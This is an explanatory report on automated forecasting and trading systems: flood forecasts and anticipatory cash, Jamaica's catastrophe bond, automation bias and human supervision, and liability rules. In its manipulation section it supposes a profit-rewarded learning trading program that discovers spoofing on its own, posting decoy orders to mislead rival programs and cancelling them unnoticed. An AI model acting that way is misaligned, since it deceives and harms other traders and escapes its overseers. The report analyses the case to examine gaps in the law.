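Google publishes its flood forecasts on a free website, Flood Hub, and in many countries also through Search, Maps and Android notifications, according to Google Research's *Flood Forecasting*. A person may therefore hear about a flood from Google before any local official has decided to issue a warning. But Google Research's *Flood Hub* describes its flood conditions as "approximate" and "for informational purposes only", and tells users to check official sources. That advice is less helpful where official forecasts are poor, which is where Google most wants to reach people.

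National services can now run the model themselves. *The next chapter in flood resilience* (Nearing and Cohen, 2026) announced that Google had released the model's code in June 2026 so that these services could build it into their own work. The WMO has tried AI river forecasting with Google and the national services of the Czech Republic, Nigeria, Uruguay and Viet Nam to complement national forecasts. Under this arrangement, officials use the model's output as advice and make the decisions themselves, much as they do at the National Hurricane Center.

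### Cash before a flood

Aid agencies usually send money after a disaster. Some now send it when a forecast passes a threshold, so that people can move their children, food and animals before a flood arrives. A false alarm does less harm here than in an evacuation, because families still have the money if the flood doesn't reach them. The agency loses the good that the same cash might have done elsewhere.

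The charity GiveDirectly tried using flood forecasts to trigger cash payments in Kogi, Nigeria, in 2024. Consultants turned Google's river forecasts into maps of the expected flooding, and the charity planned to pay once the maps showed 20% of a community's area under water. Staff checked the forecasts every day against residents' reports of the water level. GiveDirectly's *How AI helped send cash just before floods hit in Nigeria* (2025) says these reports revealed some early flooding that the AI might have missed.

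The charity paid $105 each to 3,250 people between 29 August and 6 October, before the flood peaked on 21 October. Another 1,400 people were paid on 24 October, three days after the peak, because staff had paused payments in two areas to resolve doubts about identity. The charity's summary says that all of the roughly 4,600 recipients were paid before the peak, but by its own dates about 30% were not. The forecast came early enough to pay everyone in time, and a better river model would not have prevented the delay caused by the identity checks.

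All 53 communities flooded, so the trigger raised no false alarms, though it was tested in only one bad flood season. Recipients' incomes and food supplies improved, but GiveDirectly had no comparison group and later gave them another $210, so it is unclear how much the early payment helped.

A randomised trial in north-eastern Nigeria provides better evidence. In *Impacts of anticipatory cash to small-holder farmers and livestock owners* (2023), the International Rescue Committee reports that households given cash before the peak of a flood went less hungry and resorted to fewer harmful ways of coping than households given it afterwards. But the later payment arrived about two months behind schedule, so the trial can't separate the benefit of paying before a flood from the benefit of avoiding a long delay after it.

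A trigger also depends on how its designers define a flood. When a river in Belgium flooded in January 2024, it was roughly a five-year flood by the gauge's records. The same flow counted as at least a 20-year flood on the scale of ECMWF's model, which underestimates that river's peaks. A scheme that paid out for 20-year floods would have paid if it used the model's scale, but not if it used the gauge's.

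### Jamaica's catastrophe bond

Insurance can avoid forecast errors by basing payment on a measurement taken during the disaster. One way to do this is with a catastrophe bond, in which investors put up money and earn interest for risking it. If a disaster meets the conditions in the contract, the investors lose some or all of their money, and the insured country receives it without anyone having to assess the damage first.

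Jamaica's bonds, which the World Bank issues, divide the island and the surrounding sea into 19 boxes. Each box has a threshold for the air pressure at a storm's centre, because lower pressure means a stronger storm. If the storm crosses a box with its pressure below the threshold, Jamaica receives at least 30% of the cover, and the share rises in a straight line to 100% as the pressure falls. Suppose a box pays 30% at 960 millibars and 100% at 920. The payout at a pressure P between those limits is:

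Payout = 30% + 70% × (960 − P) / 40

Jamaica would receive 65% of its $200 million cover, or $130 million, at a pressure of 940 millibars. It would receive $60 million at 960 millibars and nothing at 961.

Two hurricanes tested the $150 million bond that the World Bank issued in 2024:

| | Beryl, July 2024 | Melissa, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Path | Passed just south of Jamaica | Struck Jamaica directly |
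| Catastrophe bond | Nothing | $150 million, the full amount |
| Caribbean insurance pool | $26.9 million | $91.9 million |

Beryl's pressure was about 959 millibars when the storm was closest to the coast. The payout thresholds in the two boxes it crossed were 950 and 940, according to Artemis' *Jamaica battered by hurricane Beryl, but IBRD catastrophe bond appears safe*. The next box had a threshold of 960, so the same storm would have triggered a payout there. Meenan calculates in *Hurricane Beryl* that Jamaica would have received at least $45 million if the storm had passed 15 km further north or its pressure had been 10 millibars lower.

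After Hurricane Melissa, an independent company checked the storm's path and pressure, as reported by the National Hurricane Center, against the terms of the contract (World Bank, 2025). It confirmed the full payout nine days after landfall. The formula involved no machine learning, and people did the calculation, so the payout was not automated in the way an earthquake alert is. But those people had no power to decide whether Jamaica deserved the money.

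The actuary Xuan You, in *Beryl Missed, Melissa Paid*, uses the two storms to explain basis risk, the danger that a measured trigger doesn't match the real damage. Beryl caused serious damage, but Jamaica received nothing from the cover it had paid for. The Bretton Woods Project (2024), which campaigns on the World Bank's policies, criticised the bond's very specific conditions and the returns of about 15% that investors in such bonds were then earning.

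Meenan disagrees that the trigger failed. Jamaica had bought the bond for disasters expected about once in 42 years, while Beryl was only its fifth most costly storm in 25 years relative to its economy. The storm cost the government between $85 million and $200 million, and it had a $207 million line of credit for disasters, apparently unused, as well as the payment from the insurance pool. This argument is convincing for Beryl, because Jamaica had deliberately kept the bond for something worse. But a slow, wet storm with fairly high pressure could still cause a disastrous flood without triggering the bond.

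Jamaica raised its cover to $200 million with a new catastrophe bond in May 2026. The World Bank's *Third Catastrophe Bond for Jamaica* (2026) puts the chance of a payout at 3.86% a year, or about once in 26 years. If the odds stay the same, the bond has an 85% chance of paying nothing over its four years. Investors receive 6.75% a year for the risk, or $13.5 million, while the expected payout is about $5 million a year. Jamaica therefore loses money on average, and the bond is a good bargain only if a dollar in the weeks after a catastrophic hurricane is worth at least 2.7 times as much to the government as a dollar in an ordinary year.

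## How well people supervise automated systems

Banks, regulators and weather services often reassure the public that a person remains in charge. That person may approve each action beforehand, watch the system and step in when something looks wrong, or review its overall results later. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes these as the three usual models of human oversight. The stricter models need much more time, and many systems don't allow enough for them.

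### The time a supervisor needs

| System | Approving each action | Watching and stepping in | Reviewing afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast market-making program | Impossible, because an order may last only a few hundred microseconds | Possible, but thousands of orders may go out before anyone reacts | Possible within a day |
| Earthquake alerts | Uses up the whole warning for people near the earthquake | Staff can only cancel an alert that people have already received | Possible |
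| Hurricane forecasts | Forecasters have about three hours | Forecasters can correct a forecast six hours later, or sooner | Possible, with final errors after the season |
| Monthly investment decisions | An hour's delay costs little | Managers have weeks to change their minds | Possible, but a reliable record takes decades |

Human supervision works when a fault does its damage slowly enough for a person to react. Knight Capital's faulty router lost the firm more than $460 million in 45 minutes, or about $10 million a minute if the loss grew steadily. If an alert had appeared after five seconds and someone had stopped the router 30 seconds later, the loss would have been about $6 million. Knight's staff had enough time to prevent most of the loss, but they spent it looking for the fault.

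A later review can reveal problems that aren't visible in any single action, such as a model whose wind forecasts are slightly too low every time, but it can't undo a bad trade or recall an alert.

### Missing the errors of a reliable system

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system more than its accuracy justifies. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of error. People make errors of commission when they follow bad advice, such as a trader who buys on a faulty signal. They make errors of omission when they miss a problem that the system did not flag, as when a forecaster overlooks a dangerous storm because the model shows none.

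A 2016 review cited in *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) found that people made significantly more of these errors with automation that was always highly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied.

Simple arithmetic helps explain why. Suppose a supervisor notices 80% of a program's errors but also objects to 5% of its correct outputs. For every 1,000 outputs, the results are:

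| Program's error rate | Errors noticed | Correct outputs questioned | Objections that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80 | 45 | 64% |
| 1% | 8 | About 50 | 14% |
| 0.1% | 0.8 | About 50 | 1.6% |

The supervisor is equally skilled in every row. But people who find that 98% of their objections are wrong will probably stop objecting, and then they will let the rare real error through.

A nursing experiment shows how much wrong AI predictions can impair human judgment. *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025), the researchers' own account, reports that 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses each reviewed ten past intensive-care cases and rated how worried they were about each patient. When the AI's predictions were most accurate, participants separated emergencies from other cases 53% to 67% better than they did without AI. When the predictions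 were most misleading, they did 96% to 120% worse. The AI predicted poorly in some cases that nurses found easy on their own, and the nurses did not reliably notice when it was wrong.

If nine in ten of a tool's predictions improved nurses' performance by 60% and the tenth made it 108% worse, the average would still be a 43% improvement. A hospital that looked only at the average would adopt the tool without learning that it sometimes misled nurses about easy cases.

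The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's suggested labels for data. They corrected fewer wrong suggestions when a correction took extra work, or when they had more favourable attitudes towards AI. Citigroup's trader was in a similar position in 2022, because overriding the warning took less effort than reading all of it.

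Training may reduce automation bias, though the evidence is modest. Kahn and colleagues asked 236 cadets at West Point, the American military academy, to identify targets in a hypothetical scenario. The cadets gave an answer, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. They showed less automation bias than 702 members of the public of similar age and education. But the cadets volunteered, nothing serious depended on their answers, and they took the test later than the public did, so greater familiarity with AI could explain part of the gap.

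### Abandoning a program after it errs

People can also trust a program too little. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies with 2,367 participants in total. In the first, participants used information from business students' applications to predict how well the students had done. Some saw how a statistical model performed on 15 students, some saw their own results, some saw both and some saw neither. They then chose whether to be paid for their own forecasts or the model's on ten more students, at $1 for each close forecast.

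The model was more accurate than people in all five studies. But participants who had seen it perform were less likely to choose it, even if they had watched it beat the human forecasts. Dietvorst and colleagues concluded that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person who makes the same mistake.

Dropping a useful program because of its mistakes is a particular danger in trading, where even useful programs are often wrong. A program that predicts the direction of the price correctly 55% of the time will probably make five wrong predictions in a row in its first 100, so a manager who drops every program after such a run will drop most of the good ones.

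Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, seem to have found the opposite. They asked 202 people to guess a person's weight from a photograph, gave them advice and let them revise the guess. Everyone received the same advice, 163 pounds, but some were told that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people. The researchers measured how far each person moved towards it:

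Weight on advice = (final guess − first guess) / (advice − first guess)

On average, participants moved their guesses 45% of the way toward advice attributed to an algorithm and 30% of the way toward advice attributed to people. Someone who first guessed 143 pounds and was advised 163 would therefore move to 152 if the advice was attributed to an algorithm, or 149 if it was attributed to people. The true weight was 164 pounds, so both groups should have moved further.

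The two sets of results are consistent. Logg and colleagues point out that participants in the 2015 studies who had not seen the model perform also chose it more often than the human forecaster. People seem to trust an algorithm at first and lose that trust when they see it make mistakes. The preference for algorithms also weakened when people chose between an algorithm and their own judgement. Professionals who regularly made forecasts used the algorithm's advice less than ordinary people did, and were less accurate as a result.

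*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, also by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts, even slightly. A weather service could let forecasters move a model's predicted storm track up to a fixed distance. They might then accept a model they would otherwise ignore, and the limit would cap the harm from a bad adjustment.

### What the public prefers

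*In Praise of Computation* found that people were about evenly divided when choosing between a human and an algorithm across a range of settings. Many moved towards the algorithm after learning something about it, but many others did not change their minds.

Trust in algorithms also depends on the type of decision. Dietvorst and Bartels (2022) cite research in which people preferred human fund managers to algorithms for investment choices with moral undertones. A saver might therefore let a program spread money across an index, but want a person to decide whether the fund should own a weapons maker.

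*From Binary to Bilingual* (2025) reports that researchers have begun to study public trust in AI translations of National Weather Service information. Trust in a translation differs from trust in the forecast itself, since a resident may doubt the Spanish wording of a hurricane warning but still believe the predicted track, or the reverse.

### When a person and a program do better together

If people trusted a program exactly when it was right, the two together would beat either alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, tested this by combining 370 results from 106 experiments. The effects below are in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores vary, and a positive number means that the combination did better:

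| Comparison | Effect |
|---|---|
| Combination against the person alone | +0.64 |
| Combination against the better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| The same, for choosing among set options | −0.27 |
| The same, for creating content | +0.19 |
| The same, when the person was better alone | +0.46 |
| The same, when the AI was better alone | −0.54 |

The gain for creating content was small enough that it could be due to chance. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, which is also how official hurricane forecasts are made.

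People can lower the accuracy of a program that is better than they are. In one set of experiments on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% of the time when they saw an AI's answers, but the AI alone was right 73% of the time. Suppose they overruled the AI on 20 reviews out of 100 and were right on eight of those. They would correct eight errors but change 12 right answers to wrong ones, and 73 + 8 − 12 = 69. When there are only two possible answers, overruling the AI improves accuracy only if people are right more than half the times they do it.

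In a bird identification task, the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 81%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. That would fit the 2025 hurricane season, when forecasters could consult Google's model but mostly had larger track errors than the model did.

*AutoAnalysis* (2026), by the same researchers, updates the work for generative AI using almost entirely different studies. Across 420 papers, people working with AI beat people alone by 0.53 but fell 0.35 short of whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 results, because few experiments also tested the AI alone. AI agents selected the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked a sample of 30 papers at each stage. The close match with the 2024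 findings makes a serious error less likely, though both analyses could have the same gaps because of what the experiments they cover left out.

Some combinations of people and AI perform better than either alone. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), people answered 55.5% of questions correctly alone, and people working with the language model GPT-4o did better than GPT-4o alone. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses in which mixed groups of people and AI models were the most accurate. The people and the models made different kinds of mistakes, which partly cancelled out, much as errors do when a weather service combines physics-based and AI forecasts.

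Dividing the work is another promising approach. In the 2026 analysis, combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of a task, although this correlation doesn't show that dividing the work caused the better results.

Explanations are a less dependable aid to supervisors. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) cites a 2021 experiment in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's advice whether it was right or wrong. Vaccaro and colleagues found in 2026 that explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone. Both findings can be true, because accepting more advice helps on average when the AI is usually right, but it doesn't help a supervisor notice when the AI is wrong.

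### Weather forecasters who work with learned models

*Exploring the Usefulness of Machine Learning Severe Weather Guidance* (Flora, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) describes a controlled experiment with forecasters in spring 2022. Two groups predicted tornadoes, large hail and damaging wind for one-hour periods. Both could use an experimental physics-based ensemble, and one also had probabilities from a machine learning model. Both groups had an hour to draw their forecasts and another to update them.

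National Weather Service forecasters who had the machine learning model scored 20% to 25% higher for wind and hail than those without it, on a measure that rewards catching events without raising false alarms. The gain for tornadoes was over 50%, but there were few tornadoes. The model did not make forecasters significantly more confident, and those who had it reported looking at more products, so it did not reduce their work.

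This is good evidence that the model helped forecasters. But the experiment did not test the learned model alone, so it can't show whether the forecasters improved on the model's own forecasts. Participants also tended to be keen on new tools.

Two studies of river forecasts reached conflicting results. In *The Value of Forecasters-in-the-Loop in Real-Time Flood Forecasting*, Tran, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that forecasters using conventional models beat machine learning up to 96 hours ahead, even though the learned models received the actual weather and the forecasters had only imperfect predictions of it. The study covered 50 places in California and Nevada, and the learned models could do better at very short range, according to Eos' *Keeping Humans in the Loop Improves Flood Forecasting*.

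McEachran, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge‐Guided Machine Learning for Operational Flood Forecasting*, found nearly the reverse. Human forecasters were more accurate for the first 12 to 18 hours, and the learned model was significantly better after that. Differences between the rivers or between the learned models could explain the conflict. The forecasters in both studies worked with conventional models, so neither study tested how well they would do with a learned model's help. A flood agency would have to test that on its own rivers.

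Forecasters' attitudes do not seem to be the main obstacle. For *National Weather Service (NWS) Forecasters’ Perceptions of AI/ML* (2024), Wirz, Demuth and colleagues interviewed 29 forecasters between 2021 and 2023 and found them cautiously open to AI. The researchers told 17 of them from the start that a new product used AI, but did not give the other 12 that label. Labeling the product as AI did not hurt forecasters' opinion of it. The forecasters' worries included being replaced or removed from the process. A 2021 survey, *An Assessment of How Domain Experts Evaluate Machine Learning in Operational Meteorology*, also found few differences in how participants judged learned models and other guidance.

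None of these experiments tested professional traders. Traders find out quickly whether a prediction was right, which might teach them when to trust a program. But they also see every mistake it makes, and in the 2015 studies, seeing mistakes led people to avoid a better forecaster.

### Losing the skill to step in

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge described how automation takes over routine work and leaves people with the cases it can't handle. Those are often the hardest cases, and people now face them with less practice. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) lists Bainbridge's paper among the main works on how automation erodes human oversight.

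Suppose a forecaster used to adjust 200 storm tracks a year by hand and now adjusts only the two that look wrong, which are probably for unusual storms. The forecaster may still know the theory but will have had little recent practice judging how far to move a track.

Financial firms also worry about staff losing skills. Berchem's *An eye on AI in financial services* reports that a University of Cambridge survey of 628 firms, AI suppliers and regulators identified "collective forgetting" as a key risk. The term refers to staff forgetting how to intervene by hand, which they may need to do in a crisis. The survey records concern about this loss but does not measure the loss itself. The experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues combined in 2026 also do not establish how working with AI affects skills over time.

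A hurricane centre that copied the most accurate model might reduce its average error immediately but, over several years, lose the people who could recognise the model's worst failure. It could limit this loss by having forecasters regularly draw their own storm tracks for practice while the official forecast followed the model.

### What helps a supervisor

Good supervision depends first on calibrated trust, or trusting a system as much as its record justifies in the situation at hand. A forecaster who knows that an AI model predicts storm tracks well but underestimates strong winds should follow its track forecast and question its intensity forecast. The forecaster could not learn to do this from a single accuracy figure for the whole model.

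People also need practice at catching failures, which a reliable system rarely provides. If a trading program makes one serious error in ten weeks, adding a simulated error each working day gives its supervisor 50 more chances to practise in that time, and the firm learns how many they catch. AI Frontiers similarly recommends testing people together with an AI when it performs well, moderately and badly, and keeping the results separate.

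Asking people to decide before they see the AI's answer also reduces over-reliance, according to research cited in *Trusting the Tool*. A hurricane forecaster could sketch a storm's track before opening the AI model's forecast, then explain any large difference. High-speed orders are placed too quickly for a person to do this.

Staff have to know before an emergency who has the authority to stop trading. A kill switch achieves little if a junior trader must first find a manager, or expects blame for stopping a program that turns out to be working correctly. Firms can write down the conditions under which anyone on duty may stop trading, and promise not to punish reasonable false alarms.

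None of this helps when the harm arrives faster than a person can act. Only an automatic limit, set beforehand, can stop it then.

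## Who answers for a harmful trade or a wrong forecast

When an automated trade or a forecast does harm, people may want compensation, an explanation or someone to punish, but they often get only one. For example, a regulator can fine a trading firm while the investors who lost money get no money from the fine, and a court can clear a forecaster while families still want to know why no warning came.

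### The penalties on Knight Capital and Citigroup

A trading firm answers to its regulator for whatever its program does, and the regulator does not have to find the employee who made the mistake. In October 2013 the SEC fined Knight Capital $12 million for inadequate controls, in its first case under the rule that makes brokers control their access to exchanges. Nobody at the firm had wanted the trades, but the charge did not depend on intent or on who had left the old code on the eighth server.

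British regulators dealt with Citigroup's mistyped order in the same way. In May 2024 the FCA fined the bank £27.8 million and the PRA fined it £33.9 million, both after a 30% discount for settling. Germany's regulator, BaFin, also fined Citigroup's European arm about €13 million.

| | Knight Capital, 2012 | Citigroup, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Firm's own loss | More than $460 million | $48 million |
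| American or British penalties | $12 million | £61.6 million, or about $78 million |
| Penalties compared with the loss | 2.6% | About 160% |

The fine added little to Knight's punishment, because the loss itself nearly bankrupted the firm and a rival took it over the following year. The fine mattered more at Citigroup, because the bank's own loss was small compared with the disruption it caused in other people's markets. In both cases the regulators applied rules about controls, which cover learned models as fully as hand-written ones, and a firm cannot escape them by showing that its model was impossible to predict.

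Investors who lost money are in a much weaker position. Suppose someone lost €200 by selling 500 shares at €9.60 during a five-minute dip from €10. They would have to prove that the firm owed a duty to a stranger in the market and that its order, not someone else's, lowered the price. A lawsuit would cost far more than €200, and any fines go to the state. Exchanges can cancel trades at plainly wrong prices, but on the day of Knight's failure they did so in only six stocks. Knight was accountable to its regulator, but most of the people who lost money trading with it had no practical claim.

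### Personal responsibility in Britain

A fine on a firm ultimately falls on its shareholders, who did not write or approve the code. After the 2008 financial crisis, Parliament created the Senior Managers Regime so regulators could also hold individual executives responsible. It has covered banks since 2016 and most other British financial firms since 2019.

Each senior manager has a written statement of their responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule in one of those areas, a regulator can fine or ban the manager, but only if it proves that the manager failed to take the steps someone in that position could reasonably have taken to prevent the breach. People who approve trading algorithms, or check that the algorithms follow the rules, usually rank below senior managers, and their firm must certify every year that they are fit for the job.

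The closest precedent is from the bank TSB, which moved its customers to a new computer system in 2018, leaving many unable to access their accounts. TSB later paid £48.65 million in fines. In 2023 the PRA fined the bank's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620. It found that he had not done enough to ensure the supplier building the system was ready, and had relied too readily on the supplier's assurances. A manager who accepts an AI supplier's word about safety could face similar criticism. In the 2026 British survey, most firms relied mainly on such assurances.

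The same approach would work for a learned trading model. Suppose a head of trading approves a market-making program that later buys far too much in a fast market. The regulator would examine whether the manager had taken precautions within their control, such as having the program tested in fast markets, putting a hard limit outside the model and making sure somebody would see the alarm. It would not have to show that the manager could have predicted that purchase.

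In a 2024 speech, Hall of the Bank of England said that managers need more than a simplified understanding of how an algorithm behaves. He argued that a manager who deliberately chooses a highly complex program over a simpler one is responsible if the added complexity causes a problem. This was his personal view, not a statement of the law. A manager who accepted it would have a good reason to prefer the network with 7,000 parameters to the one with 3 million, unless the larger one was clearly better.

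### The Treasury Committee's criticism

Nobody disputes that the regime applies to AI, but firms have complained that they don't know how much a senior manager must do to satisfy it. The House of Commons Treasury Committee took up the complaint in January 2026. Its report, *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (2026), concluded that the FCA and PRA were not doing enough to manage the risks of AI. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, a central theme was how regulators would supervise AI with broad principles when Britain has no rules specific to it.

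The committee asked the FCA to publish comprehensive, practical guidance by the end of 2026 on consumer protection and on how much assurance senior managers should have about AI that might cause harm.

In April the Treasury, the Bank of England and the FCA rejected criticism that they were taking a wait-and-see approach to AI. Wiles (2026), in *Regulators reject AI “wait and see” criticism*, reports that they emphasised existing rules, which already cover AI. The FCA pointed to 2024 guidance on how the Senior Managers Regime applies, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026). The committee had asked what a responsible person has to do, but this reply explains only who is responsible.

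The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* records that when regulators consulted firms about AI in 2022, respondents said existing governance structures and the Senior Managers Regime were sufficient. Firms had an interest in avoiding new rules. But a firm can be satisfied with a rule and still want to know how a regulator will apply it to a model that changes every week.

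The FCA's new guidance, *AI in financial services* (2026), published on 19 October, gives examples of good and poor practice drawn from supervision and from its schemes for testing AI. LawFuel's *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI* (2026) lists the guidance's three main subjects as the treatment of consumers, governance and accountability, and operational resilience. Governance and accountability bear directly on the committee's request. But David Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, thinks the guidance does little to clarify what regulators expect, according to Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026).

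On 24 November the FCA repeated that a firm and its senior managers keep their regulatory obligations when they use AI agents, so they can't shift the blame to the agent, as Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026) reports. But a manager still has to guess whether, for example, three weeks of testing is enough for an agent that its supplier updates every month. The first enforcement case will probably do more to settle such questions than another statement of principle would.

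The FCA is considering letting firms notify it of senior manager appointments for some roles, instead of waiting for its approval. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *FCA Senior Manager Reforms Could Open Door To Bad Apples* warn that unsuitable people could be appointed. The change would not affect a manager's liability after a failure, but regulators would have one less chance to prevent the failure.

AI suppliers may also bear responsibility. The Treasury can designate a company as a critical third party, which lets regulators directly supervise the services it provides to financial firms. The committee wanted the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of 2026, and in April the Treasury said it expected to make its first decisions this year. Without designation, regulators mostly have to work through the firms that buy the services.

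### Manipulation and the problem of intent

Many market manipulation offences require intent, unlike rules on controls. One is spoofing, which Navinder Sarao admitted after the 2010 crash. In the first criminal conviction for spoofing, the intent was easy to find.

In 2011 Michael Coscia, a trader in New Jersey, used two programs that placed small orders he wanted to trade and large orders he did not want to trade on the opposite side of the order book. The large orders moved the price towards his small ones, and the programs then cancelled the large orders within a fraction of a second. On the Chicago Mercantile Exchange about 36% of the small orders traded, compared with 0.08% of the large ones. Coscia made about $1.4 million in under three months. The programmer testified that Coscia had asked for large orders that would act "like a decoy". A jury convicted him in 2015, the judge sentenced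 him to three years in prison, and an appeals court upheld the conviction in 2017.

A learning program could discover the same trick without anyone asking for it. In the invented example, buyers want 300 shares at €10.00 and sellers offer 200 at €10.02. The queue imbalance is 0.2, and rival programs using the earlier formula calculate a 60% chance of a rise. A program trying to buy shares then offers to sell 800 at €10.02. The imbalance drops to (300 − 1,000) / 1,300, or −0.54, and the rivals' estimate drops to 25%. They lower their prices, and the program buys at the lower price and cancels its own offer. If its developers rewarded it only for profit, trial and error might lead it to repeat this thousands of times, and at first nobody at the firm might know.

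According to the Congressional Research Service, the CFTC generally has to establish four things to prove manipulation: the defendant could influence the price, the price was artificial, the defendant caused the artificial price, and the defendant specifically intended to cause it. For a learning program, trading records could establish the first three, but the fourth requires a state of mind, which the program does not have in the legal sense.

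Two things limit this problem. First, firms monitor their programs, and a record in which only one order in a thousand is executed is hard to miss. If staff understand the pattern and leave the program running, a prosecutor could use that decision as evidence of intent. Second, some laws against manipulation don't require intent. A separate CFTC rule against deceptive trading also covers recklessness. Under the EU's Market Abuse Regulation and the British version of it, an order can count as manipulation if it gives or is likely to give a false signal about supply, demand or price, whatever the trader meant. The trader can defend the order by showing a legitimate reason and accepted market practice. The problem is therefore greatest in criminal law and in the American offences that require specific intent.

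### Whose knowledge counts when two programs trade

Singapore's highest court has considered a related problem, in a case about a contract rather than manipulation. On 19 April 2017 a fault at Quoine, a cryptocurrency exchange, cut off its order book from outside prices, and the book became nearly empty. A market maker called B2C2 had a program with a fallback for such conditions, which offered the currency ether for 10 bitcoin each, about 250 times the usual price. Quoine's software bought at that price because it was forcibly closing two customers' positions. B2C2 sold about 309 ether for 3,092 bitcoin, when they would have sold for about 12 bitcoin in total at the market price.

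Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued. Quoine argued that the contracts were void because B2C2 must have known that the buyers were making a mistake. But nobody at B2C2 knew about the trades when they happened, so the court had to decide whose knowledge counted.

In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), the majority looked at what the programmer knew from when he wrote the program until the trades took place. He had set the price of 10 bitcoin to protect B2C2 in unusual conditions, and the judges did not find that he had planned to exploit another trader's error. B2C2 therefore won its claim that Quoine had broken the contract. One of the five judges dissented and would have asked whether a reasonable trader who learned of the circumstances would have recognised the mistake at once.

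The majority's test suits a program that does only what its programmer wrote, as the courts stressed B2C2's did, but it works less well for a program that learns. Suppose one engineer designs the network, another chooses the training data, and the firm retrains it every week. If the program then adopts a price that only makes sense as a trap for a faulty rival, none of the engineers may have thought of it, and under the majority's test the firm would count as knowing nothing. The dissenting judge's approach would avoid this result because it depends on what a reasonable person would make of the trade, not on what the programmer expected.

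### Proposals to close the gap

Azzutti, Ringe and Stiehl argue in *The Regulation of AI Trading from an AI Life Cycle Perspective* that existing rules are dangerously inadequate for programs that can manipulate markets or collude without human intent. They propose binding requirements that become stricter with the risk of the method, combining checks before release with sanctions afterwards. Regulators would follow a model from design through training to daily use, so they would not have to reconstruct somebody's intentions after the harm.

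Another proposal, from a study that the Congressional Research Service describes, would require developers to prevent their AI from manipulating markets. A firm would then break the law if it never tested whether its program profits from orders it cancels. This seems fairer than pretending that a program had an intention, and it gives firms something definite to do.

Holding firms liable for every misleading order would go too far. A market maker may cancel nearly all its orders simply because prices have moved. If it could be punished for each cancellation, it would quote less often or demand a wider spread. Any rule based on effects therefore needs a defence like the European one for legitimate trades. A firm can use that defence only if it can explain what its program was doing. This is harder with an opaque model, so a firm that chooses one takes on more risk of being held liable.

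### Trading under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act classes some financial uses of AI as high-risk, such as judging a person's creditworthiness and pricing life and health insurance, but not trading. Its strictest requirements, such as human oversight and record-keeping, therefore do not apply to trading programs. According to *The AI Act is coming for your trading system* (Glah, 2026), these requirements start only on 2 December 2027 even for high-risk systems, after a delay adopted in July 2026.

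Linklaters' *MiFID II* notes that a trading system can still fall into the Act's limited-risk category. This would bring transparency duties if, for example, clients placed orders through a chatbot. The maximum penalty for most breaches of duties under the Act is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

The EU's ordinary rules on algorithmic trading apply in any case, but national supervisors do not enforce them uniformly. ESMA (2026) said it issued its briefing because supervisors had diverged on testing, outsourcing and pre-trade controls.

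The Act also does little for victims, because it mainly imposes duties that regulators enforce. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make it easier to sue over harm from AI, but dropped it in 2025. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products sold after 9 December 2026, makes software developers liable for some harm without proof of fault. It covers injury, death and damage to property, but not purely financial loss, so it will not help an investor who sold during a flash crash.

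### Why weather services are rarely liable

In the United States, people can sue the federal government for negligence only where Congress has allowed it. The Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946 permits many such claims but excludes, among others, those over officials' use of discretion and those over harm caused by wrong information. A bad forecast can fall under both exclusions. A federal court relied on them to reject a claim from a man whose wife and children drowned when Hurricane Audrey struck Louisiana in 1957.

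The leading case is *Brown v. United States* (1986). In November 1980 a storm much stronger than forecast hit Georges Bank, a fishing ground off Massachusetts, and four lobster fishermen died. The wind sensor on a government weather buoy there had been broken for months. A trial judge held the government liable because it had neither repaired the buoy nor warned sailors that its data was missing. The appeals court reversed, reasoning that how much to spend on buoys and how to forecast from imperfect data were policy choices that courts should not second-guess whenever a forecast turned out wrong.

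The trial judge had relied on a 1955 case in which the Supreme Court allowed a claim against the government after the Coast Guard let a lighthouse lamp go out and a barge ran aground. The appeals court said the broken buoy was different because the government makes a definite promise about where the rocks are when it runs a lighthouse, while people know a forecast can be wrong. This reasoning is more convincing for the forecast than for the failure to mention the broken sensor.

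A better reason for immunity than the difficulty of forecasting is that liability could distort warnings. The city in the earlier example should act once the chance of disaster exceeds 5%. If its weather service had to pay for missed storms but not for needless evacuations, the service's cheapest course would be to warn at a 1% chance, or even less. Residents would get many more false alarms and might stop listening. Making the service pay for false alarms too would remove that bias, but then every forecast would expose it to a claim.

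The protection is not complete. In 1967 an appeals court held the government liable after air traffic controllers failed to tell an airliner's crew that visibility at the airport had fallen. In *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988), the Supreme Court clarified that the protection covers officials who make judgements based on policy, but not those who ignore a specific, mandatory instruction.

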